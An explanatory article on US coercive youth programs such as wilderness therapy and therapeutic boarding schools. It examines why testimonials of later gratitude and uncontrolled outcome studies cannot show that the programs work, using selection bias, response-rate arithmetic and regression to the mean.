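# Coercive youth programs and testimonials of later approval: what outcome research shows

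## The programs and the argument from later gratitude

A coercive youth program is a residential or outdoor program that a minor must enter by order of a parent or court and is not free to leave. Boot camps, wilderness therapy and therapeutic boarding schools are the best-known kinds. They operate mainly in the United States and take teenagers for reasons ranging from suicide attempts and heavy drug use to truancy, running away and quarrels at home. Critics call the field the "troubled teen industry".

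Former participants disagree sharply about what the programs did to them. Many who report harm call themselves survivors. Others say that they resisted at the time but are grateful now, and program owners and trade groups cite them when critics attack the programs. A testimonial of later approval is a statement that an intervention was good or right, made afterward by a person who did not choose it. Judging how much such a testimonial can prove requires outcome research and, where the use of force is concerned, ethical argument.

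### The three kinds of program

A boot camp puts young offenders through military drill, physical training and strict discipline. The U.S. *Stop Institutional Child Abuse Act* (2024) describes it as an experience "designed to simulate characteristics of basic military training or correctional regimes". Offenders usually enter through a juvenile court, as an alternative to being locked up. Private businesses have also sold programs called boot camps to parents. According to the ABA Journal's *Troubling Treatment*, Chelsea Filer spent two months at a boot camp in the Mexican desert after her mother agreed to her transfer from a boarding school run by the same company.

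Wilderness therapy combines weeks or months of outdoor living with therapeutic elements, and in the United States parents usually pay for it. In *Wilderness Therapy Programs*, a research review for the Washington State legislature, Cramer and Wanner (2022) found no single definition of the term. In some programs, small groups backpack for several days to several months, setting up a new camp every few days or weeks. In others, participants live in one camp, for two to four months in shorter programs and five to twelve in longer ones. Some programs employ mental health professionals who run individual and group sessions, while others have no licensed therapist and offer time for reflection and practice in settling conflicts.

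A therapeutic boarding school is a year-round private residential school that combines classes with behavior control and group therapy. Stays are long. The Conversation's *Why it's unclear whether private programs for troubled teens are working* draws mainly on interviews with 14 former students of one such school, who had spent an average of 14 months there. *Totalistic Programs for Youth* covers 30 adults who had been in 25 different programs of several types, with an average stay of 20 months.

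Roughly 80 percent of those who attend wilderness therapy go on to a boarding school or residential treatment center, according to industry estimates reported in Kaplan's *There isn't much science supporting wilderness therapy for teens*. Someone who later praises "wilderness" may therefore be looking back on a year or more of consecutive treatments.

### Entry, price and numbers

Parents can place a teenager privately without the teenager's agreement. An insurance-appeals worker told Utah Stories, in *Healthy Utah* (2018), that Utah became the center of the business partly because patients there cannot check themselves out of treatment before they turn 18, whereas in California they can at 14. State and local agencies also send young people from foster care and juvenile probation to some of the same programs.

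Many parents hire a transport company to take their child to a program. Filer was 15 when two large men woke her in the middle of the night and told her that she was leaving "the easy way or the hard way". Will White, a historian of wilderness therapy who founded a program himself, told The Salt Lake Tribune (*Nearly half of Utah's wilderness programs for 'troubled teens' closed*, 2024) that some people in the field once wanted every teenager to arrive this way because "We're going to take their power away." White added that the tactic now puts some parents off. It is still used, and in November 2026 *I worked as a wilderness therapy guide* (Williams, 2026) called for a ban, describing transport as by far the most talked-about trauma among the teenagers in the program.

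The programs are expensive, and insurers seldom pay for them. Cramer and Wanner cite a survey of 28 wilderness programs that charged an average of $558 a day plus a one-time fee of $3,194, or about $20,000 for 30 days and $53,000 for 90. Transport adds $2,000 to $3,500, according to Kaplan, and the boarding school or treatment center that follows can charge from $8,000 to nearly $20,000 a month. The Gibbonses, an Illinois family in that article, spent more than $182,700 on ten months of treatment for their daughter Katherine and recovered $32,200.

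Nobody knows how many minors go through these programs. The Week (2024) reported that there is no reliable count even of the facilities. The largest estimate in circulation, 120,000 to 200,000 young people at any given time, includes those placed by courts and child welfare agencies. It appears in Mater's *The Troubled Teen Industry and Its Effects*, an oral history of one treatment center, and in *The TTI Handbook* (2025) by the advocacy group Unsilenced, which concedes that the number is hard to establish because reporting is not required. For placements by parents alone, *Totalistic Programs for Youth* gives about 57,000 a year. The Conversation estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 young people spend at least part of a year in a program. Kaplan estimates 5,000 to 6,000 a year in wilderness therapy, and an older article on CYC-Net, a child care network, gives 10,000 to 14,000 for the private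 "emotional growth" business. *How Utah became the leading place to send the nation's troubled teens* (Miller, 2022) reports that Utah alone received about 20,000 young people between 2015 and early 2022.

The estimates differ partly because some count everyone in residence on a given day and others count everyone placed in a year, with or without the public cases. The rest of the spread comes from a lack of data. The 2024 act ordered a national study to identify the available data, but the federal health department is unable to start it for now, according to the *Statement on Implementation of the Stop Institutional Child Abuse Act Study* from the National Association of Therapeutic Schools and Programs (NATSAP), the main trade group. Without a count of those who entered the programs, nobody can say what share of them is grateful.

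The older figures probably overstate the current size of the private side of the field. In May 2024 Utah had five youth wilderness programs, down from an average of about 11 over the preceding decade, and one licensed for 82 teenagers had eight. In July 2026 Utah revoked a second license of Provo Canyon School, a treatment center where Paris Hilton says staff abused her as a teenager, according to the Associated Press's *Paris Hilton says she feels 'peace' after Provo Canyon School loses second license* (2026). NATSAP is closing. In October 2026 its board told members that the association had lost half its membership and could not afford to defend the lawsuits against it, according to a letter reprinted in All Kinds of Therapy's *NATSAP Board Announces Closure* (2026).

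### From Synanon to the private programs

Much of the method in these programs comes from Synanon, a group that started in 1958 and offered to cure heroin addicts by having members "break" newcomers through isolation and verbal attack. The Seed, a Florida program for young drug users that received its first federal grant in 1970, took its approach largely from Synanon. According to a book review in ICSA Today (2016), a magazine about cultic groups, parents who had been involved with The Seed started Straight in 1976 and copied The Seed directly. Straight became one of the largest teen treatment chains of the 1980s. A dissertation by Brown traces the history further, to the World Wide Association of Specialty Programs and Schools, the now-defunct Utah network that ran both the school and the boot camp where Filer was held. Szalavitz (2007), in *The Cult That Spawned the Tough-Love Teen Industry*,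 counted at least 50 programs whose treatment philosophy descends directly or indirectly from Synanon. Wilderness therapy grew instead out of the Outward Bound expeditions of the 1940s. In the western United States, it began at Brigham Young University, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *How Utah became the birthplace of the once-lucrative wilderness therapy industry* (2024).

### Gratitude as a selling point

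Parents usually choose a program in a crisis, within days or weeks, and other families' stories reach them more easily than research does. Many people regard these anecdotes as sufficient evidence for a therapy, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Tainted Love*. The *Utah Stories* article, for example, reports praise that parents repeat, such as "Wilderness therapy saved my family", and calls these quotes a testament to the programs' efficacy. Asked in 2024 about the industry's troubles, Devan Glissmeyer, co-founder of the Utah program Second Nature, urged prospective families to talk to current and former families who were "more than willing to share their life-changing and at times life-saving experiences".

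Those speakers are mostly parents, who made the choice, whereas a testimonial of later approval in the strict sense comes from the person who had none. Justin Levine's, in the ABA Journal, is about as strong as such testimonials get, and there is no reason to doubt it. Levine had severe anxiety and was getting into trouble at school. After two months of wilderness therapy in North Carolina, Levine went to Telos Academy, a residential program in Utah, and at first resisted therapy but grew to love the triathlon training. Levine graduated in 2016, earned a neuroscience degree, returned to Telos as an instructor and researcher, and reports never having seen abuse there.

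When criticized, programs also cite this kind of evidence in statistical form. *An Oklahoma boarding school promised help for troubled girls* (The Frontier, September 2026) presented accounts by 24 former students of New Lifehouse Academy, who described a regime of control and isolation. The director of the organization that runs the school replied, in part, that national research on its network's graduates had found positive outcomes in sobriety, family relationships and well-being.

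### The argument, step by step

Spelled out, the defense goes like this:

1. The program held a teenager who did not want to be there.
2. That person now says that it was a good thing.
3. So the program worked.
4. So the program was right to use force.

A parent with a brochure in hand adds one more conclusion, that the program will work for the next teenager as well.

"It worked" means that the person is better off than they would have been without the program, and only evidence about what would have happened without it can support that causal claim. Whether it was right to use force is a moral question that depends on when benefit to a person justifies overriding their will, which no outcome study can establish. Some defenders skip the causal claim and treat the later approval as consent given after the fact, which philosophers call subsequent consent.

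Whether a program works does not settle whether forcing a teenager into it was justified. A program might help and still have been wrong to use force, for instance if a voluntary treatment near home would have helped as much. Parents might also have been justified in trying a program that did nothing for their child. Erin Gibbons sent her daughter Katherine away after the fifth emergency room visit in a year, convinced that the girl would otherwise die. Whether that decision was defensible depends on what Gibbons knew that day and what else was available, not on what Katherine thought a year later.

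### What it takes to show that a program worked

Katherine thought that treatment had helped, "because I don't know where I would be if I hadn't received it". To know whether it helped, she would need to compare her outcome with the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to her without the intervention. Nobody, including Katherine, can observe how she would have been at 18 had she stayed in Illinois. Her case also shows how many things can change at once. An evaluation during the wilderness program found that her earlier diagnosis of bipolar disorder was wrong, and she came off a drug that she says had made her "super manic". A correct diagnosis at home might have brought much of the same benefit.

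Suppose 100 teenagers enter a program and 70 are doing well two years later. If 70 would have been doing well anyway, the program didn't raise that number, but it could still collect 70 sincere testimonials. If only 60 would have been doing well without it, the program helped at least ten teenagers, but readers can't tell from the testimonials which ones.

Researchers estimate the counterfactual with a *comparison group*, similar people who did not get the intervention. NATSAP has reported that about 85 percent of relatives or guardians saw significant improvement that was still present 12 months after admission. A comparison group would show how many relatives of similar teenagers who stayed home would have said the same. Some certainly would have. The Harvard psychologist John Weisz pointed out to Kaplan that people tend to seek treatment when a problem is at its worst, so they are likely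 to be better six months later whatever anyone does.

The groups being compared have to be alike at the start, and teenagers whose parents could pay $50,000 are not much like those whose parents could not. *Random assignment* addresses this problem by letting chance decide who gets the program. For example, a court might draw lots to send half of its eligible offenders to boot camp and the other half to ordinary probation. Apart from the program, the groups then differ only by chance, even in traits nobody measured, and with enough people those differences are usually small.

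Studies often report their results as an *effect size*, which is a difference or change measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, so using it as the unit makes it possible to compare studies with different questionnaires. If depression scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the program group ends up 5 points better than the comparison group, the effect size is 0.5. On the common scale that Cramer and Wanner use, an effect size of up to 0.2 is small and one of 0.8 or more is large. Many studies of wilderness therapy instead report the change in the same people from before to after the program, which can be large even if the program had no effect.

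For yes-or-no outcomes such as rearrest, studies often report an *odds ratio*, the odds of the outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other. If 50 of 100 boot camp graduates are arrested again, their odds of rearrest are 50 to 50, or 1. If 60 of 100 people in the comparison group are arrested again, their odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The odds ratio is then 1 divided by 1.5, or about 0.67. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups.

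Some former participants are grateful and others were harmed, sometimes at the same school, and neither group need be lying or deluded. In interviews for The Conversation by a sociology student who had also been sent to a therapeutic boarding school, five of 14 people said they had benefited, five saw no difference and four said the stay had made their lives worse. Most of the 19 people in Mater's oral history described harm, and one of them believed that an earlier wilderness program had saved their life. Some people hold both views. A former participant wrote in The Daily Utah Chronicle (2024) that nature- and adventure-based therapy "saved my life" and also left scars.

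Former participants, both the grateful and the harmed, are the best available witnesses to what staff did and how it felt, and there is no general reason to think either group is mistaken about that. But people who say "it saved my life" or "it ruined my life" are also comparing the life they had with the one they would have had without the program, which nobody observed.

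## Who gives testimonials and who is missing

Most teenagers who enter a program never talk about it publicly. Those who do may differ from the rest, often in ways that affect what they think of it. The error that results from this difference is called *selection bias*.

### From admission to brochure

Of everyone a program admits in a given year, some leave early because a parent has second thoughts and brings them home. Some run away, as Mary Baerg did from New Lifehouse Academy one night in September 2024 after taking off an ankle monitor, according to The Frontier. Others, like Chelsea Filer, move to a different program and may appear on neither program's list of graduates. Anyone who dies during or after the program is missing too. A parent usually has to make the decision to leave early, so the missing are likely to include many of the families who lost faith in the program.

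In long programs, more people can be missing from testimonials because they didn't graduate than for any other reason. Adult & Teen Challenge, the Christian network to which New Lifehouse belongs, is best known for treating adult addicts in residence for a year or more. John Castellani, then its president, said that 25 to 30 percent dropped out in the first four months and another 10 percent in the next eight, according to the New York Times' *Church-Based Projects Lack Data On Results* (2001). That would leave 60 to 65 percent to graduate, but WORLD's *Teen Challenge's newest challenge* put the graduation rate at 20 percent.

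Later figures don't establish a graduation rate. The network reported 11,392 students and 2,703 completions for 2018, according to *A Faith-Based Social Capital Approach for Those in Drug and Alcohol Recovery*, a case study from the federal health department. Completions equaled 24 percent of students, but even if nobody dropped out, a 12-month program would graduate only about half of the people it served in a calendar year, because the other half would still be enrolled at the end of December.

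After graduation, people change phone numbers, and some want no further contact with the program. Many who receive a survey ignore it. The program then chooses whom to quote. Sara Trollinger, founder of House of Hope, a Florida program for teenagers, told Congress in 2001 that it had a 95 percent success rate in returning them to their families. She said the most powerful part of her presentation was a set of "randomly selected testimonies" in the committee's packet, according to the House Committee on Government Reform's *Effective Faith-Based Treatment Programs* (2002). Even a random selection from the letters a program has on file leaves out everyone who never wrote one.

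### Parents and employees as witnesses

Parents often speak in the teenager's place, and they are easier to find several years later. A follow-up study of Straight, the 1980s treatment chain, asked parents how satisfied they were and about their child's drug use, suicidal thoughts and church attendance. Chatfield's *Setting the Record Straight, Part 4* reports that one former client said his parents had filled out the survey on his behalf.

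Other witnesses work for the program. At the 2001 hearing Ron Frederick, who had been homeless and addicted in Brooklyn before entering Teen Challenge as an adult, told the committee, "I am a living testimony as to the proof that they work." He also said that he now ran Teen Challenge's industrial shops and that the program had sent him to college. There is no reason to doubt his story, but people who stay on as staff mostly approve of the program, and their income and friendships come to depend on it. HHS put the share of graduates among the network's staff at about half. Justin Levine also returned to his program, Telos, as an instructor.

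Former participants and parents would have a similar conflict of interest if a program paid them for referrals, but it is unclear how often programs do this. Some testimonials come from people who are still in a program. Roberts (2026) reports in *Former Resident Alleges Abuse, Forced Labor at Teen Challenge of Oklahoma* that the operator of New Lifehouse, in its reply to a former resident's lawsuit, admitted encouraging residents to share personal testimonials in front of others but denied forcing anyone to do so.

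### What a 90 percent approval rate can hide

Suppose 1,000 teenagers enter a program and 400 graduate. The program surveys the graduates, 120 answer, and 108 of them approve of having been sent. The program can then report a 90 percent approval rate.

Nobody knows what the other 880 think. They are the 600 who did not graduate and the 280 graduates who did not answer.

- If none of the 880 approves, the share among all entrants is 108 ÷ 1,000, or 10.8 percent.
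- If all of them approve, it is (108 + 880) ÷ 1,000, or 98.8 percent.

Neither extreme is likely. If 60 percent of the silent graduates and 30 percent of the non-graduates approve, that adds 168 and 180 people and brings the total to 456, or 45.6 percent of entrants. But the 60 and 30 percent figures are guesses that the survey cannot confirm.

Even with 10,000 entrants, the range would still run from 10.8 to 98.8 percent if the proportions stayed the same. The usual margin of error, about 5 points either way for 120 answers, doesn't capture this uncertainty. It covers only chance variation in a random sample, and people who choose to answer are not a random sample.

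This result can occur without any cheating. Suppose the 400 graduates are evenly split, with 200 approving of the program and 200 disapproving. If 54 percent of those who approve answer the survey (108 people) and only 6 percent of those who disapprove do (12 people), 90 percent of respondents will approve. A smaller difference in response rates distorts the result less. If approving graduates are three times as likely to answer as the others, a 90 percent result means that 75 percent of graduates approve. Both calculations leave out participants who did not graduate.

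### The Straight follow-up

Friedman, Schwartz and Utada published their study of former Straight clients in the *Journal of Substance Abuse Treatment* in 1989, with funding from the federal drug research institute. It covered 222 people, of whom 147 had graduated and 75 had dropped out. Eighty-five percent reported using drugs less than when they started the program, 74 percent said it had helped them, and 70 percent were satisfied with it.

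Including dropouts was a strength that many studies cited by programs lack. The sampling is harder to defend. Chatfield, a former client and a critic of Straight, points out that the researchers chose the 222 participants from 330 possible candidates without explaining how. Half of the participants agreed only after being contacted more than once. Schwartz, who supplied the data, was Straight's medical director and knew many of the families personally. Chatfield also puts the number of dropouts at 183. If those 183 and the 147 graduates make up the 330, then all 108 people missing from the study were dropouts.

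The drop in drug use is doubtful for another reason. At intake, staff asked whether clients had used each drug, without specifying a period, while the follow-up asked about the last month. Someone who had tried a drug once, a year before admission, could therefore be counted as having improved. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not tell how much of the improvement was due to treatment. According to Chatfield, they also found that clients' drug use fell by the same amount however long they stayed, from under a month to 28 months, which makes it harder to credit the program.

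### The Teen Challenge surveys

Wayne Gray, who directs the Oklahoma branch of Adult & Teen Challenge, cited "national research" in his response to the former students of New Lifehouse but did not name a study. The outcomes he listed match those in a survey that the network commissioned from researchers at Evangel University, a Christian university in Missouri. If he meant that survey, it included no graduates of programs for teenagers, because only people who had completed an adult program lasting at least 12 months were eligible.

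For the *Adult and Teen Challenge Outcome Study Report* (Washburn, Kelly and colleagues, 2019), staff at 74 of the network's 186 adult centers contacted 968 recent graduates, who could earn a $20 gift card by answering. The researchers kept 340 responses, a response rate of 35 percent. Of these respondents, 266 (78 percent) had stayed sober since leaving.

More than half of the respondents had worked for the network since graduating, and nearly a third lived in its housing. Among those serving as staff or interns, 86 percent had stayed sober, compared with 69 percent of those who had returned to their own communities. The researchers wrote that the results were "likely skewed towards success" and advised against generalizing to all the centers. Ninety-two percent of respondents were highly satisfied with the program, and those who had used drugs or alcohol since leaving were about as satisfied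 as those who had not. A graduate's satisfaction is therefore a poor indicator of whether the treatment achieved its main aim.

The public announcements left out most of these cautions. Adult & Teen Challenge (2019) wrote that 78 percent of graduates remain sober, and gave that figure as the answer to a question about the program's success rate. It included the response rate but not how many respondents were on staff. In the university's press release, Hedlun (2019) also applied the figure to graduates in general. On its own page of studies, Adult & Teen Challenge refers more carefully to "the 340 sample respondents".

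An older figure, 86 percent, has an even weaker basis. The New York Times traced it to the network's summary of a dissertation by Aaron Bicknese, who located 59 graduates with Teen Challenge's help and compared them with people who had been through short hospital programs. The graduates reported returning to drugs less often than the hospital group as a whole, but not less often than the hospital patients who kept attending Alcoholics Anonymous. They were also far more likely to have jobs, though 18 of the 59 worked for Teen Challenge. Others attribute the same 86 percent to a study from the 1970s. In *Validating Our Outcomes*, Global Teen Challenge's president, Jerry Nance, admitted that when leaders quote success rates "we are just making estimated guesses", but he also wrote that "Our graduates are proof that the Teen Challenge program works."

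The Minnesota branch did better by hiring an independent evaluator, Wilder Research. For *Following up with graduates of Minnesota Teen Challenge* (2010), interviewers selected 238 of 315 graduates and reached 141 by telephone, about a tenth of them teenagers. Among those reached, 74 percent reported no drug or alcohol use in the previous six months. The evaluators noted that they did not know the outcomes of the graduates they could not reach.

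The arithmetic from the invented program also applies to these studies. The last column of the table shows the lowest and highest each result could be if everyone who might have answered had.

| Study | Could have answered | Answered | Reported result | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman, Schwartz and Utada (Straight) | 330 candidates | 222 (67%) | 74% said it helped | 50–82% |
| Wilder Research (Minnesota) | 238 selected graduates | 141 (59%) | 74% sober for six months | 44–85% |
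| Washburn and colleagues (national) | 968 contacted graduates | 340 (35%) | 78% sober since leaving | 27–92% |

For the two Teen Challenge surveys, the ranges still leave out everyone who quit. An opinion piece in HuffPost assumed that half of those who enter the Minnesota program never finish and counted them all as failures, which cut the 74 percent to 37 percent. Researchers call an analysis that keeps everyone who started *intention to treat*. The 37 percent figure underestimates success among dropouts, some of whom surely stay sober, and overestimates it among graduates who did not answer the survey, because it assumes that they did as well as those who answered. Counting those graduates as relapsed too would lower the figure to 22 percent.

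### Samples of critics

Survivor samples have the same weakness. People who feel that a program harmed them often join survivor groups, where researchers and reporters often look for interviewees. Grateful former participants have little reason to join. Suppose that 60 of the same 1,000 entrants answer a call posted in such a group and 54 of them report harm. That is again 90 percent, but the true share among all entrants could be anywhere from 5.4 to 99.4 percent. The brochure and the exposé could each accurately report 90 percent of their own respondents, even if both covered the same program in the same year.

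The accounts of the 24 former students in The Frontier therefore cannot show what share of New Lifehouse students had similar experiences. The 14 people interviewed for The Conversation cannot show this either. They split almost evenly between reporting benefit, harm and no difference, but they still may not be representative.

For *Adult Perspectives on Totalistic Teen Treatment*, Chatfield (2018) had volunteers fill out a questionnaire that measured, among other things, the quality of their experience, then interviewed 30 of them from higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups. This ensured that the interviews covered both better and worse experiences. The interviews cannot show how common each kind is, because Chatfield set the mix and everyone had volunteered.

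### What each kind of sample can prove

A single reliable account is enough to show that something happens. Levine's account shows that a teenager can resist treatment at first and later be glad of it. Accounts by former students can show that a school used a particular punishment, especially when people who attended years apart describe the same thing. But accounts from volunteers can't show how often either happens, no matter how many there are.

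This limit weakens the defense of the programs more than some of the complaints. If staff injured a girl while restraining her, that is serious even if it happened to only one student. But a critic who says that most students come out traumatized needs a rate, and so does a program that tells parents it works. Parents deciding about their own child need to know how students usually fare and how often things go badly.

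A usable approval rate doesn't require a huge study. Suppose an independent researcher draws 200 names at random from the 1,000 admitted, including those who left early, and persuades 180 to answer. If 108 of them approve, the same number behind the program's 90 percent figure, the reported rate is 60 percent. Depending on how the other 20 would have answered, the rate for all 200 is between 54 and 64 percent, and sampling error adds about 7 points either way for the full 1,000.

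## Wilderness therapy and boarding school studies without a comparison group

Most studies of wilderness therapy and therapeutic boarding schools test the same teenagers before and after the program and usually find a large improvement. But they have no comparison group, so they don't show whether the program worked. A survey of former participants wouldn't show this either, even if all of them answered.

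### The best evidence for the programs

Some of the most impressive results for wilderness therapy come from a 2016 meta-analysis (a statistical average of many studies) that covered only programs whose clients pay privately. It pooled 36 studies with 2,399 participants, who improved on all six kinds of outcome. The effect sizes were 0.46 for personal effectiveness, 0.75 for observed behavior, and between 0.49 and 0.55 for self-esteem, clinical measures such as depression, relationships with other people, and the belief that one controls one's own life.

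*A Meta-Analysis of Adventure Therapy Outcomes and Moderators* (Bowen and Neill, 2013) covers 197 studies with 17,728 participants. Its scope is broader than wilderness therapy, because adventure therapy includes ropes courses and indoor exercises as well as expeditions. Participants improved by an average effect size of 0.47 between the start and the end of a program and kept that gain afterward.

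*Report of Findings from a Multi-Center Study of Youth Outcomes* (Behrens and Satterfield, 2006) is the best-known study of private boarding schools and treatment centers. It covered 993 teenagers at nine programs in five states. Parents rated their child on a standard list of 113 problems, such as "truant" and "cries a lot", and the teenagers rated themselves on a matching list. By the parents' ratings, the average teenager arrived with more problems than 97.5 percent of ordinary adolescents and left with more problems than 67 percent. The teenagers rated themselves as less troubled on arrival, but also reported clear improvement. In a second report, in NATSAP's *Journal of Therapeutic Schools & Programs* (2011), the same researchers found that most of the gains held for up to a year after discharge.

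NATSAP's *Wilderness Therapy Longitudinal Outcomes* (2026), a summary for parents, describes the longest follow-up. Joanna Bettmann and colleagues tracked more than 1,000 teenagers who had attended wilderness programs, treatment centers or boarding schools between 2018 and 2022. Parents reported steep improvement during treatment and then little change for up to six and a half years.

Some of these studies have discharge data for fewer than half of their participants. Behrens and Satterfield had ratings from both admission and discharge for only 403 of the 993 teenagers and 211 parents. They also excluded 50 teenagers who turned out to need a different kind of treatment, after finding that this group had improved less on most scales. NATSAP's own research network had enrolled 3,041 clients by the end of 2010, but the results in its journal rest on the 983 with discharge data, and 640 of those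 came from a single wilderness program. The 983 were similar to the others at admission, but the researchers could not rule out that the missing teenagers had done worse.

Missing data are not the main problem, though. Much of the improvement might have happened without the program.

### Regression to the mean

Parents usually send a child away when the child's problems are worse than usual. When researchers select people at an extreme point and measure them again, the second scores tend to be closer to the average, which is called *regression to the mean*.

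Very high scores tend to fall even without treatment because they reflect both lasting and temporary trouble. A teenager may have been depressed for years and also have just gone through a breakup, or the parent may have filled out the form the morning after a call from the police. Teenagers with very high scores tend to have both kinds of trouble at once. Six months later, the depression may well remain, but the effect of the breakup or the police call will usually have faded, which lowers the score.

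The size of the shift depends on how closely the first and second scores are related. Take an invented problem scale on which teenagers in general average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose the correlation between two measurements some months apart is 0.6, where 1 would mean that everyone keeps their place exactly and 0 that the first score tells nothing about the second. A program enrolls teenagers who average 70. The expected second score is the general average plus 0.6 times the distance from it:

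50 + 0.6 × (70 − 50) = 62

The group has improved by 8 points, or 0.8 standard deviations, and nobody has treated anyone. That is more than any of the six average effects in the 2016 meta-analysis. (The comparison is rough, since meta-analyses usually divide by the spread among participants and not by the spread in the whole population.)

The example is close to a real study by Behrens and Satterfield, whose parents' questionnaire uses a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The parents' average rating fell from 70 to 54.5. On the example's assumptions, regression would lower it to 62, which is about half of the 15.5-point drop. The correlation between the parents' two ratings was 0.38, which would give an expected second score of 57.6 and leave only about 3 points of the drop unexplained. But 0.38 is probably too low to use here, because correlations shrink in a group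 where nearly everyone starts out high.

The formula can also overstate the effect of regression. It assumes that the teenagers would drift back toward the average for all teenagers, but when parents act after years of trouble, a high score at admission doesn't just reflect a bad month. Suppose that teenagers who enter programs average 65 over the long run. A group that scores 70 at admission would then have an expected second score of 65 + 0.6 × 5, or 68, and regression would explain only 2 points of the improvement. Regression could therefore account for most of the improvement or very little of it, depending on assumptions that nobody can check from before-and-after data.

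Lasting improvement could reflect either an effective program or regression to the mean. NATSAP describes the pattern in the 2026 study as "L-shaped", a steep fall in problems followed by a stable period, and presents the stability as evidence that the programs work. Regression also produces this pattern, because scores recorded when people are at their worst fall as temporary troubles pass, and there is no reason to expect them to return to that level.

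Supporters can cite Bowen and Neill's meta-analysis in reply. If scores improved by themselves, untreated people should have improved too, but the untreated groups gained only 0.08, and groups in other kinds of treatment gained 0.14. Participants also changed little (0.09) while waiting for their programs to begin. This is evidence that regression does not explain all of the improvement in adventure therapy as a whole.

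It is weaker evidence about private programs for teenagers in crisis. An untreated group shows how much regression to expect only if its members started out as badly off as the participants. Ordinary classmates do not start at an extreme, so their average would not be expected to regress in the same way. More than half of the 206 samples in the meta-analysis had no comparison group, and only 16 of the 206, with 664 people, came from randomized studies. Most of the studies also did not report the correlation needed for the calculation above, so Bowen and Neill had to assume it was 0.5.

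### Time, other treatment and the parents' view

Teenagers also often calm down a little as they get older, wherever they spend the time. In the nine-program study, those who completed treatment had stayed an average of 8.6 months, which can be long enough for some of this change to occur. At a follow-up six and a half years later, someone who was 15 is about 22, and problems such as skipping school and breaking curfew no longer apply.

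Other treatment may also have contributed to the results. Two thirds of the teenagers in that study had been taking psychiatric medication shortly before they arrived, and 80 percent had seen an outpatient therapist in the previous year. A new prescription, which may have helped Katherine Gibbons, can work at home as well as in Utah. The 2026 study did not track therapy, schooling or living arrangements after discharge. Most wilderness clients go on to another program, so a good result years later may be due to any of several treatments or to none of them.

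The ratings come largely from parents, who had chosen the program, paid for it and lived apart from their child for months before filling out the second questionnaire. Their ratings are still useful because parents know their children well, and a teenager who resents being in a program may deny ever having had problems. Some items also measure the setting. A student at a guarded rural boarding school has few chances to be truant, so a fall in rule-breaking by the day of discharge is weak evidence of how the student will behave at home.

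Parents and teenagers agreed only weakly. Eighty-five percent of parents reported an improvement too large to be measurement error, compared with 31 percent of the boys and 48 percent of the girls. Behrens and Satterfield attribute most of the difference to the first questionnaire, on which parents described far worse problems than their children did. That is plausible, but it doesn't show whose first answers were accurate. Parents in a crisis may have overstated the problems, which would make their measured gain too large, or the teenagers may have played them down, which would make theirs too small.

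Teenagers in the study improved about equally whether they stayed a long or a short time, and whether they finished or their parents took them out against advice. This should have worried the programs more than it seems to have. The researchers were surprised and suggested, among other explanations, that programs adjust the length of stay to each teenager and that parents who pull a child out early may want to report that all is well. Both may be true, but the second implies that parents' ratings can reflect how they want their own decision to look, which would apply just as much to parents who kept paying until graduation.

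### What Washington State found

In 2021 the Washington legislature asked its research institute which kinds of wilderness therapy had strong evidence and whether they were worth the cost. Cramer and Wanner collected 530 studies of outdoor programs, 88 of which evaluated wilderness therapy for people with behavioral, mental health or substance use problems. Forty-eight of those were about youth.

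None of the studies was rigorous enough for the institute's own meta-analysis, which required a comparison group and statistical adjustment for differences between the groups at the start. Most had no comparison group, and the few that had one lacked the adjustment. The institute therefore could not estimate an average effect or weigh benefits against costs, which was most of what the legislature had asked for.

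The review was not hostile to the field, and its outside expert, Keith Russell, was a former wilderness educator who has spent much of his career studying these programs. The review reported that most of the youth studies found improvement, about 17 percent found improvement on only some outcomes, several found no change, and none found a statistically significant worsening. It also noted that four of five earlier meta-analyses, including the 2016 one on private-pay clients, had mixed studies with and without comparison groups. The effect sizes of 0.46 to 0.75 are therefore partly averages of before-and-after change, and pooling 36 studies does not remove a bias that most of them share.

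These studies would have produced much the same results whether wilderness therapy worked well, worked slightly or did nothing, so the lack of rigorous evidence does not show that the programs fail. *Wilderness Therapy* (Fisher, 2019), a review for child psychiatrists by an author with no financial interest in the field, similarly concludes that good programs may engage teenagers who would refuse ordinary treatment, but that it is unclear who benefits or for how long.

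### A study with a comparison group

The most serious attempt to add a comparison group is a 2018 paper by DeMille, Tucker and colleagues, *The effectiveness of outdoor behavioral healthcare with struggling adolescents*. They compared clients of RedCliff Ascent, a Utah wilderness program with an average stay of 80 days, with teenagers whose parents had inquired about RedCliff but chosen treatment near home. This was a good comparison because both sets of parents had been worried enough to call.

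Parents rated the 60 teenagers in each group on a questionnaire. Higher scores mean more problems, and 47 marks the border of the normal range. Both groups started at about 107. More than a year later, the RedCliff group averaged 52 and the comparison group averaged 87.

The teenagers in the comparison group never went to the wilderness, but their scores still fell by 20 points, or about 0.63 standard deviations. Researchers with only before-and-after scores could have reported a drop of this size as a moderate to large treatment effect.

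The RedCliff group improved by 36 points more than that, which is a lot. How much of the gap can be attributed to the program depends on how the researchers formed the groups.

- They began with 147 treated teenagers, whose starting scores were lower on average than those of the comparison group. After matching for age and ethnicity, they dropped the lowest scorers until 60 remained. The averages then matched, but the step built some regression into the result, because high first scores had helped to decide who stayed in. If the original pool had averaged 95, say, a correlation of 0.6 would pull the selected group down by about 5 points without any treatment.
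- Every teenager in the treated group had completed the program. Anyone who left early did not count.
- The comparison group came from about 215 families who had agreed to take part. Only 105 completed both questionnaires, and the researchers then excluded teenagers who had gone to some other residential or wilderness program, among others. This exclusion may have helped the comparison group, since it removed families for whom treatment at home had not been enough.
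- Families who enrolled could probably afford more. The researchers name cost as a likely reason why the others stayed home, and they did not compare the groups' incomes, diagnoses or family structure.

The treatments also differed greatly in intensity. Only 62 percent of the comparison group received outpatient counseling, typically for an hour or two a week, while the RedCliff group lived in treatment full-time. Some of the RedCliff group's advantage might have come from the amount of care, in which case an intensive day program near home could have produced it too. All the ratings came from parents, and the RedCliff parents had paid for the wilderness program.

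Regression to the mean and growing up affect both groups, so they can't easily explain a gap of 36 points. The study suggests that RedCliff may have helped the teenagers who finished, but it covers only one program, and the size of any benefit is unknown.

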